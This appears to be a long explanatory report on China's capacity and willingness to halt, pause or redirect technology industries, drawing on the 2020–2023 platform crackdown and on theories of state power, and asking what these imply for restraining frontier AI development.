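# Can centralized states halt, pause or redirect a technology industry, and would they do it to frontier AI?

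## What does it mean for a state to halt, pause or redirect an industry?

Governments routinely restrain industries, mostly by taxing, licensing or suing firms. A centralized state, one in which a single party, family or leader rules without serious rivals, can also order an activity to stop. China's rulers have done this to several of the country's technology businesses since 2020. Many onlookers concluded from this that a centralized state can stop an industry that a democracy could not.

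In mid-2021, The Economist's half-joking column *China offers a masterclass in how to humble big tech, right?* made a nearly full-strength version of the claim. Chinese regulators had fined Alibaba, the country's biggest e-commerce company, $2.8bn after investigating for less than four months. American prosecutors had sued Google in October 2020 and could not expect a trial before 2023, and in June 2021 a judge had dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook. Chinese agencies almost never face such a judge, because the same officials investigate, prosecute and decide the case. The column still advised Americans to keep their courts, and warned that the campaign could stifle innovation in China. Others were more tempted by China's approach. Perault (2021), in *Learning From China's Techlash*, recalls a US senator asking at a September 2021 hearing whether Washington should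 consider something like China's limits on children's gaming.

The argument is now about AI. If frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) became too dangerous to keep building, some government would have to shut down popular and profitable projects. The person who started the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* ("x risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable) compared China and the United States and could not say that America would be the one to "hit the big red button".

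### Halting, pausing and redirecting

A state halts an activity when it ends it for good, as Beijing set out to do with for-profit tutoring in school subjects. It pauses an activity when it stops it for a time, as Chinese regulators did when they froze approvals of new video games in 2021 and resumed them the following year. It redirects an industry when it pushes the industry's firms, money and staff into other work. Beijing followed its crackdown on internet companies with huge investments in AI and other fields, and The Wire China describes both as part of a long pattern of shifts in how the government approaches technology.

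In practice, these categories can be hard to tell apart. A freeze with no end date looks like a ban until somebody lifts it, and the officials running it may not know whether it will end.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that to slow or steer AI development, a state must be able to monitor training within its borders, which takes largely the same infrastructure as a full halt. Barnett makes an exception for governments that accept much lower assurance, which might rely on legal liability or on companies' own reports. Subsidies are another exception, and a big one, because a government that only wants more engineers working on chips can pay for them without inspecting anybody.

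### Capacity and willingness

This report distinguishes a state's capacity to impose a restraint from its leaders' willingness to do so. Some writers on AI safety deliberately focus on capacity alone. Barnett asks whether governments would still be able to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks, and leaves open whether they ever will believe it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, likewise defines "capability restraint" as the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it.

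People who argue from China's crackdowns often infer that the state would stop an industry from the fact that it could. Regulators blocked the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the financial technology company that Jack Ma founded, so they could presumably block an AI company too, but it doesn't follow that they would. In Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that China's leaders "like their power" and so would not let a Chinese company build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and lose control to it. His argument is about what the leaders would want, and it assumes they could achieve it.

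In September 2026, however, China's foreign ministry dismissed calls for slower frontier AI development as "fearmongering" after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made such a call. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes the ministry's response to geopolitics rather than a permanent stance. He thinks the position may well change if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

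*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is skeptical that authoritarian states have the "will and capacity" that democracies lack. Rulers who justify their power by economic growth rather than elections are in danger when growth fails, so they may have a standing reason to spare any industry that promises a lot of it.

Capacity and willingness also affect each other. Leaders have less reason to give an order if they expect officials to ignore it, and little reason to build the inspectorate needed to restrain an industry if they never intend to restrain one.

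### Despotic and infrastructural power

State capacity combines two kinds of power. In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) notes that "the power of the state" can mean either despotic or infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite may do "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who could shout "off with his head" and be obeyed at once if the victim was at hand. Her infrastructural power was weak, so anyone out of her sight was fairly safe.

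Crossing the two gives Mann four ideal types of state, with rough historical examples of each:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: Rome, ancient Egypt, Persia | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, approximately |

Democracies have considerable infrastructural power. They tax income at source, store information on everyone and can enforce a decision almost anywhere within the day, but their leaders lack the freedom to act against dominant groups. Mann thinks democratic states are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against powerful ones, and the largest technology companies surely belong among the powerful. Mann also suspects that the authoritarian governments of Nazi Germany and the Soviet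 Union gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

Distance and slow messengers partly explain why a ruler with unlimited authority can have so little reach. *The paradox of power* (Ma and Rubin, 2019) offers a less obvious reason, drawn from imperial China, where emperors had absolute authority but collected low taxes. Because no law binds the emperor, he cannot credibly promise to leave tax collectors' earnings alone, so no sensible collector would trust an offer of high pay for honest collection. The ruler may do best to pay low wages, ask for low taxes and let the collectors keep whatever extra they squeeze out of the peasantry. An earlier version of the paper adds that this arrangement works only because the court is bad at monitoring, so that weak administration substitutes for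 the promise the ruler cannot make. On this model, despotic power is itself a cause of infrastructural weakness, which is a much stronger claim than that a state can have despotic power without infrastructural power.

Today's party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct China's ministries, courts and local governments, reaches much further than the emperors did, but still unevenly. *Pandemic State-Building* (An and Zhang 2024) studies the subdistricts, the lowest formal tier of city government. In the 2010s the subdistricts tried to secure their legal position and powers, with very mixed results, because other government bodies disagreed and the leadership did not settle their disputes. The paper finds that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the same offices swiftly took over a wide range of law-enforcement powers they had never had. So China's infrastructural power can stall for a decade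 and then grow quickly when an emergency demands it.

It varies by subject as well as by place. Soifer (2008), in *State Infrastructural Power*, finds three separate things inside Mann's concept and suggests that, if anyone could put numbers on them, they should multiply:

infrastructural power = capabilities of the central state × reach across territory × effects on society

Under this formula, a zero in any term makes the total zero, so a ministry with a large budget in the capital but no presence in the provinces would have no infrastructural power. Soifer also warns against the common assumption that a state with power in one arena, such as taxation, has it in every other, such as policing. A government might be able to delete a news article within minutes but not know what a particular cluster of chips is computing.

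Mann's distinction makes the contrast between Alibaba and Google look narrower. Alibaba has a headquarters, a famous founder and a share price, so the state can easily reach it, as the Red Queen must be able to reach her victims. Fining such a company takes plenty of despotic power but little infrastructural power.

### Five measures of success

Speed, which impressed the columnist most and is the easiest to observe, is the time from the decision to the point at which the activity stops or changes. Depth is how much of the activity ended, counting whatever went underground as still running. Durability is how long the restraint lasts once leaders have turned to something else; a pause is durable if it holds for as long as they intended. Side effects are losses to people outside the target or to the state itself. The last measure is whether the officials who gave the order achieved their stated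 aim.

An order can do well on some of these and badly on others. A regulator might close every licensed firm in a trade within a week and find a year later that customers are buying the same service from unlicensed firms at a higher price. Side costs are the hardest to separate out. By The Economist's count, the five biggest Chinese internet firms lost a combined $153bn in value during the first part of 2021, while five American giants gained $1.5trn. Some of that loss was the intended punishment, but some fell on shareholders who had done nothing wrong.

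How deep a halt must be depends on the industry. If a government wants families to spend less on tutoring, removing nine-tenths of the business is a success, but the same cut to frontier AI could be a failure because one laboratory that evades the halt might be enough to defeat it. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips on which AI runs, while a few of them can run the finished model. Once a model exists, a government may also be unable to prove to its rivals that every copy is gone.

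### Who gives the orders in China

"Beijing" is shorthand for a crowd. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, set out the usual picture of Chinese AI regulation, comprehensive and top-down with little room for anyone else's agency, in order to question it. Even the central agencies compete. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whom the *Economist* columnist draws on, describes Chinese antitrust enforcement as beginning with agencies that jostle for power and influence. These bodies matter most for technology:

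- The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group around Xi Jinping at the top of the Communist Party, settles the largest questions.
- The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans and regulations, including the AI+ plan of August 2025, which according to Johnson (2025) made targets linked to AGI part of the country's modernization goals.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content and data, and vets AI services before companies offer them to the public.
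- The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the market regulator, enforces competition law and fined Alibaba.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, steers investment, energy and large projects.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecoms, electronics and software.
- The Ministry of State Security runs civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence.

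### The Chinese record and its gaps

Most of the evidence comes from China because few other centralized states have had a technology industry worth stopping. China has built internet giants and then AI models that compete at the frontier, although scholars long expected autocracies to innovate badly. To that extent, it has so far escaped what the political scientist Samuel Huntington called the "king's dilemma". In this dilemma, described in Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), a ruler who keeps tight control holds back innovation and growth, but one who loosens it may release forces that bring the regime down.

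China's government has also changed course often enough to allow comparisons between the periods before and after a change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras. Officials regulated little and invested heavily until early 2020, cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, and then loosened the rules to revive growth. An unsettled fourth era began in early 2025, after a breakthrough by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Russia and the Gulf monarchies are useful for contrast but offer fewer cases.

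The famous crackdowns are a badly skewed sample, though. Leaders cared enough about them to pursue them in public, and the companies were big enough for foreign newspapers to cover. Orders that ministers discussed and dropped, or that provinces received but never carried out, leave almost no trace. Suppose officials issue twenty orders and eight work. If outsiders hear of all eight successes but only two of the twelve failures, they would calculate a success rate of 80 percent from the known cases, when the true rate is 40 percent.

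Censorship widens the gap. The legal and security publication Lawfare reports that the Chinese state has censored articles urging it to allow foreign AI tools, and others on whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world. A commenter in the forum thread about the AI race worries that the same opacity could keep the world from learning about warning shots and reckless decisions in Chinese AI development.

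Quiet successes are also missing from the record, such as when a company shelves a product after a regulator calls, or when nobody funds a venture because investors expect officials to disapprove. The well-known cases can therefore show how an order works or fails, but not how often Chinese orders succeed. Failures that do become public deserve some extra weight, since the officials involved usually had strong reasons to hide them.

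## How does an order from China's leadership reach a company?

An order to a Chinese technology company may begin as a phrase in a meeting summary. On 11 December 2020 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about 25 people, made it a priority to strengthen antitrust enforcement and prevent "the excessive expansion of capital". The summary named no company and set no penalty. Thirteen days later SAMR, the market regulator, announced that it was investigating Alibaba. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, explains that the leaders can be this vague because they are generalists with little time for any one industry. They set a direction and leave specialist agencies to decide whom to punish and for what.

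### From signal to action

China's leaders often act only after someone lower down has raised a concern. The central bank had been drafting tougher rules for companies like Ant Group since 2018. On 24 October 2020 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, attacked the country's financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai, and officials who had kept their worries to themselves then reported them to the leadership. Within a week a committee under Vice Premier Liu He had decided that similar financial businesses should face the same rules. Four regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted Ant's share listing the next day, ten days after the speech.

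Orders about everyday conduct are much slower to take effect. According to the timeline in Caixin's *Beijing Summons E-Commerce Giants Over Excessive Competition* (2026), the Politburo vowed to prevent "vicious competition" in July 2024, and Premier Li Qiang took up the issue in March 2025. SAMR summoned JD.com, an online retailer, over food delivery in May 2025. In February 2026 it warned seven platforms about aggressive promotions, which Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein In Cutthroat Competition* (2026) counts as the third intervention in a year. Beijing's city regulator was still summoning e-commerce companies over the same problem nearly two years after the Politburo's vow. Companies set new discounts every day and no official can watch them all, whereas an exchange can stop a listing with a single notice.

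### Enforcement by campaign

When the signal is strong, Chinese agencies tend to respond with campaign-style enforcement, a short, intense drive that replaces routine regulation. Zhang, following the political scientists Sebastian Heilmann and Elizabeth Perry, traces the method to the party's revolutionary years, when it had no state to work through and mobilized crowds instead. After Mao's death the leaders resolved to end mass campaigns, but Zhao Ziyang, a former party chief, later complained that officials went back to the old methods whenever they attacked anything.

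In the modern version, agencies rush out new rules, punish companies quickly and fill the press with supporting commentary. Von Carnap and Tan, in *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes*, describe "Operation Cyber Sword", in which 14 ministries and agencies targeted everything from live-stream shopping to online advertising. It began on the day of Ma's speech, but this is probably weaker evidence than it seems that a crackdown was coming anyway, because SAMR had run operations under the same name in earlier years.

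Agencies rush to join in because it is dangerous to be seen hanging back. Zhang told The Wire China that each agency has to demonstrate loyalty and protect its turf while its rivals expand theirs. On this view, the excess is a by-product. The China scholars Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette suspect it was closer to the purpose. Zhang reports in her book *High Wire* (2024) that, in their reading, Xi Jinping's administration launched the campaign mainly to let officials "demonstrate their loyalty and competence" before the 2022 party congress.

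### The levers and how fast they bite

Few regulatory actions are faster than stopping a share listing. Officials stopped Ant's 48 hours before its debut. But this works only on a company that wants to list, and only on an exchange that Chinese officials control. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in 2021 against the advice of China's internet regulator, the CAC. Two days later, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review, and it then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Removal cuts off new customers at once, but people who already have the app can keep using it, so the pressure on the company builds gradually.

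Antitrust and data fines take months. Alibaba's took about four, which was unusually quick, and Didi's took about a year. The announcement of an investigation can do far more damage than the fine. In *How China Regulates Tech*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Zhang recounts that SAMR revealed the Alibaba investigation in one sentence on its website. The company's shares fell by more than 13 percent on the next trading day, erasing over $100bn, more than 35 times the eventual $2.8bn fine. They rose by 7 percent when the fine came. Zhang thinks SAMR meant to cause the fall, since it had never before published such a notice without warning. Some of the fall surely reflected fear about what else was coming for Ma's businesses, so we shouldn't expect every investigation to do as much damage.

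A summons, formally an "administrative interview", is faster and easier for the regulator. Officials call in executives and tell them what to change, usually in public, without first having to prove a violation. ProMarket traces the practice to a doctrine of "flexible administrative enforcement". After the Alibaba fine, SAMR and other central agencies summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct their behaviour. All 34 published promises to obey. Caixin's *Regulators Summon Trip.com, Meituan Over Train Ticket Sales Practices* (2026) reports that three agencies, including the railway regulator, summoned seven platforms in June 2026 over deceptive train ticket sales.

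But companies can easily promise to comply, so the force of a summons comes from the penalties that might follow. Ant was slow to follow the instructions from a summons in December 2020, so regulators called it back in April with a longer list. In July 2026, SAMR concluded that the travel site Ctrip had put pressure on hotels, months after local officials in Guizhou and Zhengzhou had reached the same conclusion.

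A regulator can act more quietly by withholding a licence, because it doesn't have to announce or justify anything. A company waiting to launch a product loses money every week. Withholding a licence has little effect on a product already on sale, unless a licence is due for renewal. Licences also give companies a reason to accept a golden share, a small state-held stake with special rights. Zhang says that video platforms found it easier to get the licences they needed once a government investor sat on the board.

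In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 percent of a company, a board seat and the right to review content. In January 2023 a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over content on the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). Yet in September 2025 the CAC publicly disciplined UCWeb and the news app Toutiao for their content, according to Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba's Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025). Toutiao belongs to ByteDance, where a state internet fund also has a board seat. A likely reason the stakes didn't prevent this is that the state investor can veto only what comes before the board, according to Oman Observer's *China's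 golden tech grab*. The veto could block a merger or a foreign listing, but boards seldom discuss individual posts.

Party committees give the state another presence inside companies. Yan (2025), in a review of *High Wire*, writes that companies in China, including foreign ones, must now set up party branches that directly control major decisions. This is hard to reconcile with how often regulators have to summon the same firms, because if the branches had such control, regulators could just call the branch secretary. Yan also recalls from fieldwork more than a decade ago that police who wanted immediate control of an internet company's office could unplug its broadband.

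The state can also act against executives personally. Chinese law lets officials bar citizens from leaving the country on national security grounds, and border guards can enforce the ban the same day. Ma disappeared from public view for three months after the Shanghai speech, and nobody has shown whether the state was holding him. The case of Bao Fan, a prominent technology banker, is clearer. His firm announced in February 2023 that it could not reach him, and later that he was cooperating with an investigation. Detention removes a decision-maker overnight and frightens others in the industry, but it doesn't tell the company what to change, so someone still has to deliver that instruction.

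### The 2018 reforms

Some of the agencies with these powers were new, or newly powerful, when the campaign began. Until March 2018, antitrust work was split among the planning commission, which handled price-fixing, the commerce ministry, which reviewed mergers, and an industry regulator, which handled abuses of market power with an antitrust team of about a dozen people. JD.com had complained since 2015 that Alibaba was forcing merchants to choose between the two platforms, with little result. The 2018 reorganization merged all three functions into SAMR.

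The same reforms placed the CAC directly under the party's Central Committee, beneath a commission that Xi chairs, and made it the lead agency for data security as well as content. Financial regulation changed less. The government merged the banking and insurance regulators and strengthened the central bank, but three agencies still shared responsibility for finance. This division helps explain why Ant's listing ended so abruptly. The securities regulator was hurrying the listing through while the central bank was trying to rein Ant in, and only the top leaders could settle the matter.

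Concentrated authority therefore made enforcement faster, though not always more orderly. SAMR, which still answers to the State Council, published a long, reasoned decision on Alibaba. The CAC, which has more autonomy and closer ties to the party leadership, moved against Didi within days but published only a brief account of its findings. By comparison, authority over labour stayed scattered, and signals from the leadership about platform workers led to little enforcement. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when each comes from a different field of law.

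The reforms cannot explain the timing of the crackdown, since the agencies had their new powers for more than two years before using them on the largest companies. Merging agencies did not end their rivalries either. Infighting continued within SAMR after 2018 and weakened its work, according to Yeo's review of *High Wire* in *Pacific Affairs*.

### Why Zhang expects policy to swing

Zhang's 2022 article explains both the years of inaction and the sudden severity with what she calls the HAPPY model, after its five elements:

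- Hierarchy, the most important, puts the leaders above the regulators, the regulators above the firms and the firms above the public. Officials' careers depend on their superiors, so they look upward for guidance.
- Adaptability describes the leaders, whose legitimacy rests on economic growth, social stability and nationalism. They change policy as one or another of these comes to seem more urgent.
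- Parochialism describes the regulators, who pursue their own agency's interests. The central bank worried about Ant more than other agencies did because it would have had to pay for a rescue.
- Pliancy describes the firms, which obey while lobbying and looking for gaps in the rules. Alibaba thanked the regulators for its record fine. Ant had dropped "Financial" from its name a few months before the planned listing, to look more like a technology company.
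- "Yelp" is what the public must do to get attention. Censorship muffles ordinary complaints, so customers and workers may go unheard until there are protests or worse. One delivery driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages.

Together these produce a cycle. While the leaders favour growth, regulators avoid confronting successful companies and have little reason to report problems upward. Complaints accumulate until a crisis forces the leaders to intervene, and then every agency tries to look tough. Nobody wants to tell the leaders that their campaign is going badly, so the leaders learn of the damage late and have to reverse course sharply. Zhang's 2021 draft of the article compares this to "bang-bang control", an engineering term for control that can only be fully on or fully off, as with a simple thermostat.

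*High Wire* reworks the model as a "dynamic pyramid" of hierarchy, volatility and fragility, comparing Chinese regulation to acrobats forming a human pyramid on a tightrope. Hierarchy causes volatility, as policy swings between laxity and severity. Volatility causes fragility, as investors stop trusting the state and even well-intended rules backfire. In December 2023, for example, share prices plunged after regulators published draft rules for video games, though industry lawyers had seen most of the rules before. Zhang expects officials who remember such reactions to become timid, which lets new problems grow and starts the cycle again. In an interview with Project Syndicate, republished in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she warned that regulators tend to wait until a problem is serious, when changing course is expensive.

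The model closely fits the years from 2015 to 2022, as expected, since Zhang built it to explain them. It is weaker on timing because, as Yeo points out, the conditions that would turn a lax period into a harsh one have yet to be identified. Since 2022, Chinese regulators have also used measures that fall between leniency and a crackdown. The summonses of 2025 and 2026, and moderate penalties such as the food-safety fines on seven e-commerce platforms that CMS's *China regulatory update* lists for April 2026, look more like repeated mild pressure than a swing from lax to harsh regulation.

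### Blunt force as a sign of weakness

In Zhang's account, officials go too far because they are eager to please. Denise van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023), a study of China's campaign against pollution, starts instead from the problem that leaders cannot get their officials to obey. In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, in Shandong province, after inspectors found major violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 large factories to stop production. At midnight officials cut the power to an entire industrial park, including plants that regulators had verified as compliant. They later told 412 more factories to reduce output.

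Fine-particle pollution in Linyi fell by 25 percent between January and May, though part of the drop may have been the usual improvement after winter. A senior official estimated that the ban led to 60,000 job losses and 100bn yuan (about $15bn) in defaulted loans. After several months, a looming debt crisis forced the city to lift it. Such measures were common. Between 2010 and 2015, officials halted or cut production at thousands of factories in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities.

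Van der Kamp calls this "blunt force regulation". The state imposes crude restrictions on everyone, including law-abiding firms, uses coercion to get immediate results and explains little. Leaders choose it because compliance is easy to check. Enforcing an emissions standard requires them to trust thousands of local inspectors to measure and report emissions honestly, whereas with a blanket shutdown they can see whether the factories are running and whether the air has cleared. In *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* (2023), a chapter of the book, she argues that this approach is aimed at bureaucrats more than polluters.

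Van der Kamp's data show more top-down shutdown orders in places with fewer resources for enforcement, so poor cities may close factories simply because that is cheaper than inspecting them. Goron (2023) raised this objection in an interview with her, also titled *Clean Air at What Cost?*. Van der Kamp replied that she had counted lists of firms sent down by national ministries, and that leaders would not lightly inflict such losses on the places least able to bear them. The lists establish who gave the orders but not why, since leaders might distrust local inspectors because there are too few of them. Her better evidence is that shutdowns continued at a similar intensity while environmental agencies gained staff and real-time emissions monitors. If money and equipment were the whole problem, shutdowns should have become rarer.

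### Which account fits technology companies?

Van der Kamp's reasoning helps explain why Beijing favours measures that are easy to check, such as blocking a share listing or removing an app from stores. Anyone with a phone can see whether an app is still available. It is far harder to verify that a delivery platform's algorithm gives its drivers enough time to stop at red lights.

Her explanation, distrust of local officials, fits the cases of Alibaba and Didi less well. An order to close factories passes through provincial and city officials who may have protected the polluters for years, but a few central agencies dealt with Alibaba and Didi directly. Those agencies also accused specific companies of specific offences, whereas Linyi shut plants that complied with the rules along with those that didn't.

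The 2018 reforms allow a rough test of Van der Kamp's view that severity is a symptom of weak control. If it is, the CAC, as the agency closest to the leadership, should have needed severity least, but it treated Didi more harshly than SAMR treated Alibaba. This favours Zhang, who expects agencies to overreach when no court can stop them. Van der Kamp's account could still hold if the CAC had too few staff for routine supervision, and *High Wire* describes it as short of capacity compared with older ministries. Mann's distinction explains how so powerful a body can lack capacity, which Yeo finds paradoxical. The CAC can have the despotic power to order an app's removal, which takes very few people, without the infrastructural power to inspect how thousands of companies handle their data, which takes a great many.

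Zhang and van der Kamp largely agree that a campaign's effects fade. Zhang writes that earlier campaigns did little to deter violations in the long run because the market expected them to end. Van der Kamp finds that factories resume production within months, sometimes at higher levels than before, and that officials go back to shielding them. Owners who have seen the authorities shut compliant neighbours also have little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment between campaigns.

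## What did China's platform crackdown change, and why was it wound down?

The campaign against China's platform companies, which connect large numbers of users, sellers or drivers online, lasted far longer than the factory shutdowns that van der Kamp studied. It began in November 2020, when officials stopped Ant Group's listing. Lilian Zhang's *A timeline of China’s 32-month Big Tech crackdown* dates the campaign's end to July 2023, when regulators fined Ant. By then officials had been promising gentler treatment for more than a year. They let the companies resume business but did not return everything they had taken.

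### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

Ant runs Alipay, a payment service with more than a billion users. It planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise $37bn, which would have been the largest listing on record. Kwan explains in *Tightening Regulation of Private Enterprises in China* why Ant's finances worried the regulators. In the first half of 2020 Ant earned more from arranging small loans than from payments. About 500 million people had taken out consumer loans through it in the year to June, and the outstanding balance was 1.7trn yuan (roughly $250bn). Ant had supplied only about 2 percent of the money. Partner banks and investors had supplied the rest, so they would bear nearly all the losses if borrowers stopped paying, while Ant collected fees.

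On the night of 2 November, regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. On a 1,000-yuan loan, Ant's own share would typically have risen from about 20 yuan to 300. Ant would have needed far more capital to run the same business and earned a lower return on it. The draft gave the Shanghai exchange a real reason to stop Ant's share sale, because investors had ordered shares without knowing about the rules, although the regulators had chosen when to publish them.

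Regulators then made Ant reorganize. In December 2020 they told it to return to its core business of payments, set up a financial holding company under their supervision and hold enough capital. In April 2021 they gave instructions to 13 other platforms with financial businesses, including Tencent, the country's largest video game company. In January 2023 Ant announced a new voting structure. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, writes in The Wire China that the change cut Jack Ma's share of the votes from over 50 percent to 6 percent. Regulators closed the case in July 2023 by fining Ant 7.1bn yuan, or nearly $1bn.

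The case against Alibaba was narrower. On 10 April 2021 SAMR fined the company 18.2bn yuan ($2.8bn), or 4 percent of its 2019 domestic sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites. *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025) describes how Alibaba allegedly punished merchants who refused by shutting them out of promotions and demoting their products in search results. SAMR ordered the company to stop and to report on its own compliance every year for three years.

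Didi raised $4.4bn in New York on 30 June 2021. It had 377 million active users in China, and Kwan writes that the CAC was wary of personal information and road data leaking abroad. Within a week the CAC had opened reviews of Didi, and of two truck-hailing services and a recruitment site whose owners had also just listed in the United States. Didi could not sign up new customers for the next 18 months. It left the New York exchange in June 2022, and in July the CAC fined it 8bn yuan (about $1.2bn). Creemers notes that the CAC's decision cited misconduct going back to 2015, six years before the government published the law in question.

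### What the crackdown cost

The crackdown was not the only reason investors sold Chinese technology shares. According to Bloomberg's *Why China Tech Isn’t Rebounding After Government Crackdown Ended*, a sell-off in 2021 erased more than $1trn at one point, and by 2024 Alibaba alone had lost over $600bn since the campaign began. The IMF's *People’s Republic of China* (2022), an annual review of the economy, mentions Covid outbreaks and slowing property investment as well as the policy uncertainty caused by technology regulation. American regulators were also threatening to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges.

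Khoo and colleagues isolate one part of the campaign with an event study, which compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. This removes much of the effect of lockdowns and property slumps, which drag down the whole market. After SAMR announced its investigation, Alibaba's shares fell 8 to 18 percent more than expected, depending on the exchange and the measure. After the fine, they rose by as much as 9 percent more than expected. Chinese competition law gives officials wide discretion over penalties, and investors had apparently expected a harsher one.

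Over the whole investigation, Alibaba's shares did 17 to 25 percent worse than the benchmark. The fine equalled 4.2 percent of the lost value on the short-run measure and 1.8 percent on the long-run one, implying losses of roughly $66bn and $154bn respectively. Comparable figures for Europe and the United States are 16 and 13 percent.

The larger sum, $154bn, probably reflects more than the antitrust case. Two days after SAMR's announcement, financial regulators ordered Ant to reorganize, and Alibaba owned about a third of Ant. JD.com had complained about Alibaba for years and stood to gain from the case, but its shares did 17 to 20 percent worse than expected over the same months. Investors seem to have been selling Chinese platforms in general, so the $154bn is closer to Alibaba's share of the cost of the whole campaign.

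*Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied Chinese and American platforms from 2010 to 2022. When Chinese officials opened an investigation, the target lost market value and its competitors gained. When officials closed one, the target recovered and other leading platforms that had made similar exclusive deals lost value. Consistent with this, JD.com's shares fell when SAMR fined Alibaba, as investors concluded that other companies might be next. European and American actions had only minor effects on US platforms.

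Khoo and colleagues estimate that the investigation also lowered Alibaba's gross profit margins by 7 to 9 percent. They compared the company with a "synthetic Alibaba", which combined data from similar firms to estimate how Alibaba would have done without the investigation. Lower margins are what one would expect if merchants had become freer to sell elsewhere.

Chinese technology start-ups raised a record $131bn in venture investment in 2021, even though it was the harshest year of the campaign, according to eMarketer's *China’s tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*. In a DigiChina forum, Creemers cites the record to argue that "tech crackdown" is the wrong name, since officials left robotics, semiconductors and biotechnology almost alone.

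Comparing industries explains part of the puzzle. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, compares 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, Meituan or Didi had a significant presence with 127 others, before and after China adopted antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021. After the guidelines, the 41 industries had 23 percent fewer investments a month and 17 percent fewer new firms, relative to the others. Early-stage funding fell most. Founders who started companies in these industries were also less likely to copy the big platforms' business models.

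Both groups went through the pandemic and the property slump, so comparing them should remove much of those effects too. An earlier version of the study, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023), also left out six education industries, in case the tutoring ban of July 2021 was driving the result, and still found a gap. It then repeated the comparison 500 times, each time treating 41 randomly chosen industries as if the guidelines had applied to them instead. The average gap across these trials was close to zero.

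Yet investment in the exposed industries barely fell. In the 2023 version, they averaged 3.4 investments a month before the guidelines and 3.1 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The other industries rose from 3.8 to 5.2, so most of the gap came from growth elsewhere. If investors moved money from platform businesses into other fields, the comparison counts that money twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other, and overstates what China lost overall. For a government trying to redirect capital, that shift might be a success.

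Counts of new firms are less reliable. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that the number of start-ups founded in China had fallen by 98 percent, from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (Xu, 2024) quotes the founder of IT Juzi, whose database was the source of those figures, as saying that the database includes only selected companies and may record new ones late. The founder of another data company counted around 10 million new companies of every kind in 2023, 48 percent more than in 2018. But only 12,666 companies received private equity investment in 2023, 36 percent fewer than in 2018.

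Rong and colleagues also use IT Juzi, along with a second database. Late recording would make new firms look scarcer in both of the groups they compare, so it would distort the comparison only if start-ups in the exposed industries took longer to appear in the data than other start-ups.

The evidence on jobs is also mixed. In March 2022 the CAC announced that 12 large internet companies had lost 216,800 people and hired 295,900 since July 2021, according to Global Times, a state newspaper. The CAC had reason to publish a reassuring number, and a company can hire thousands of people in one division while it closes another. Later data showed job cuts more clearly. Caixin's *Charts of the Day* (2023) calculated that six of China's ten biggest technology companies cut their staff by around 4 to 10 percent in 2022. Caixin links the cuts to both the slowing economy and the crackdown, and headcounts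 alone don't show how much each contributed.

### How the retreat unfolded

In mid-March 2022 Vice Premier Liu He promised market-friendly policies. The Politburo voiced support for the internet economy on 29 April, and Liu again expressed support for platform companies on 17 May. In ChinaFile, Xibai Xu describes Liu's March remarks as partly a response to American regulators, who had just triggered a sell-off by naming five Chinese companies for possible delisting. Share prices rose after the March and April statements, but the rallies faded because no new policies followed. In mid-May Fortune (2022) noted that the measures Liu had promised in March had yet to appear, and two months later the CAC fined Didi.

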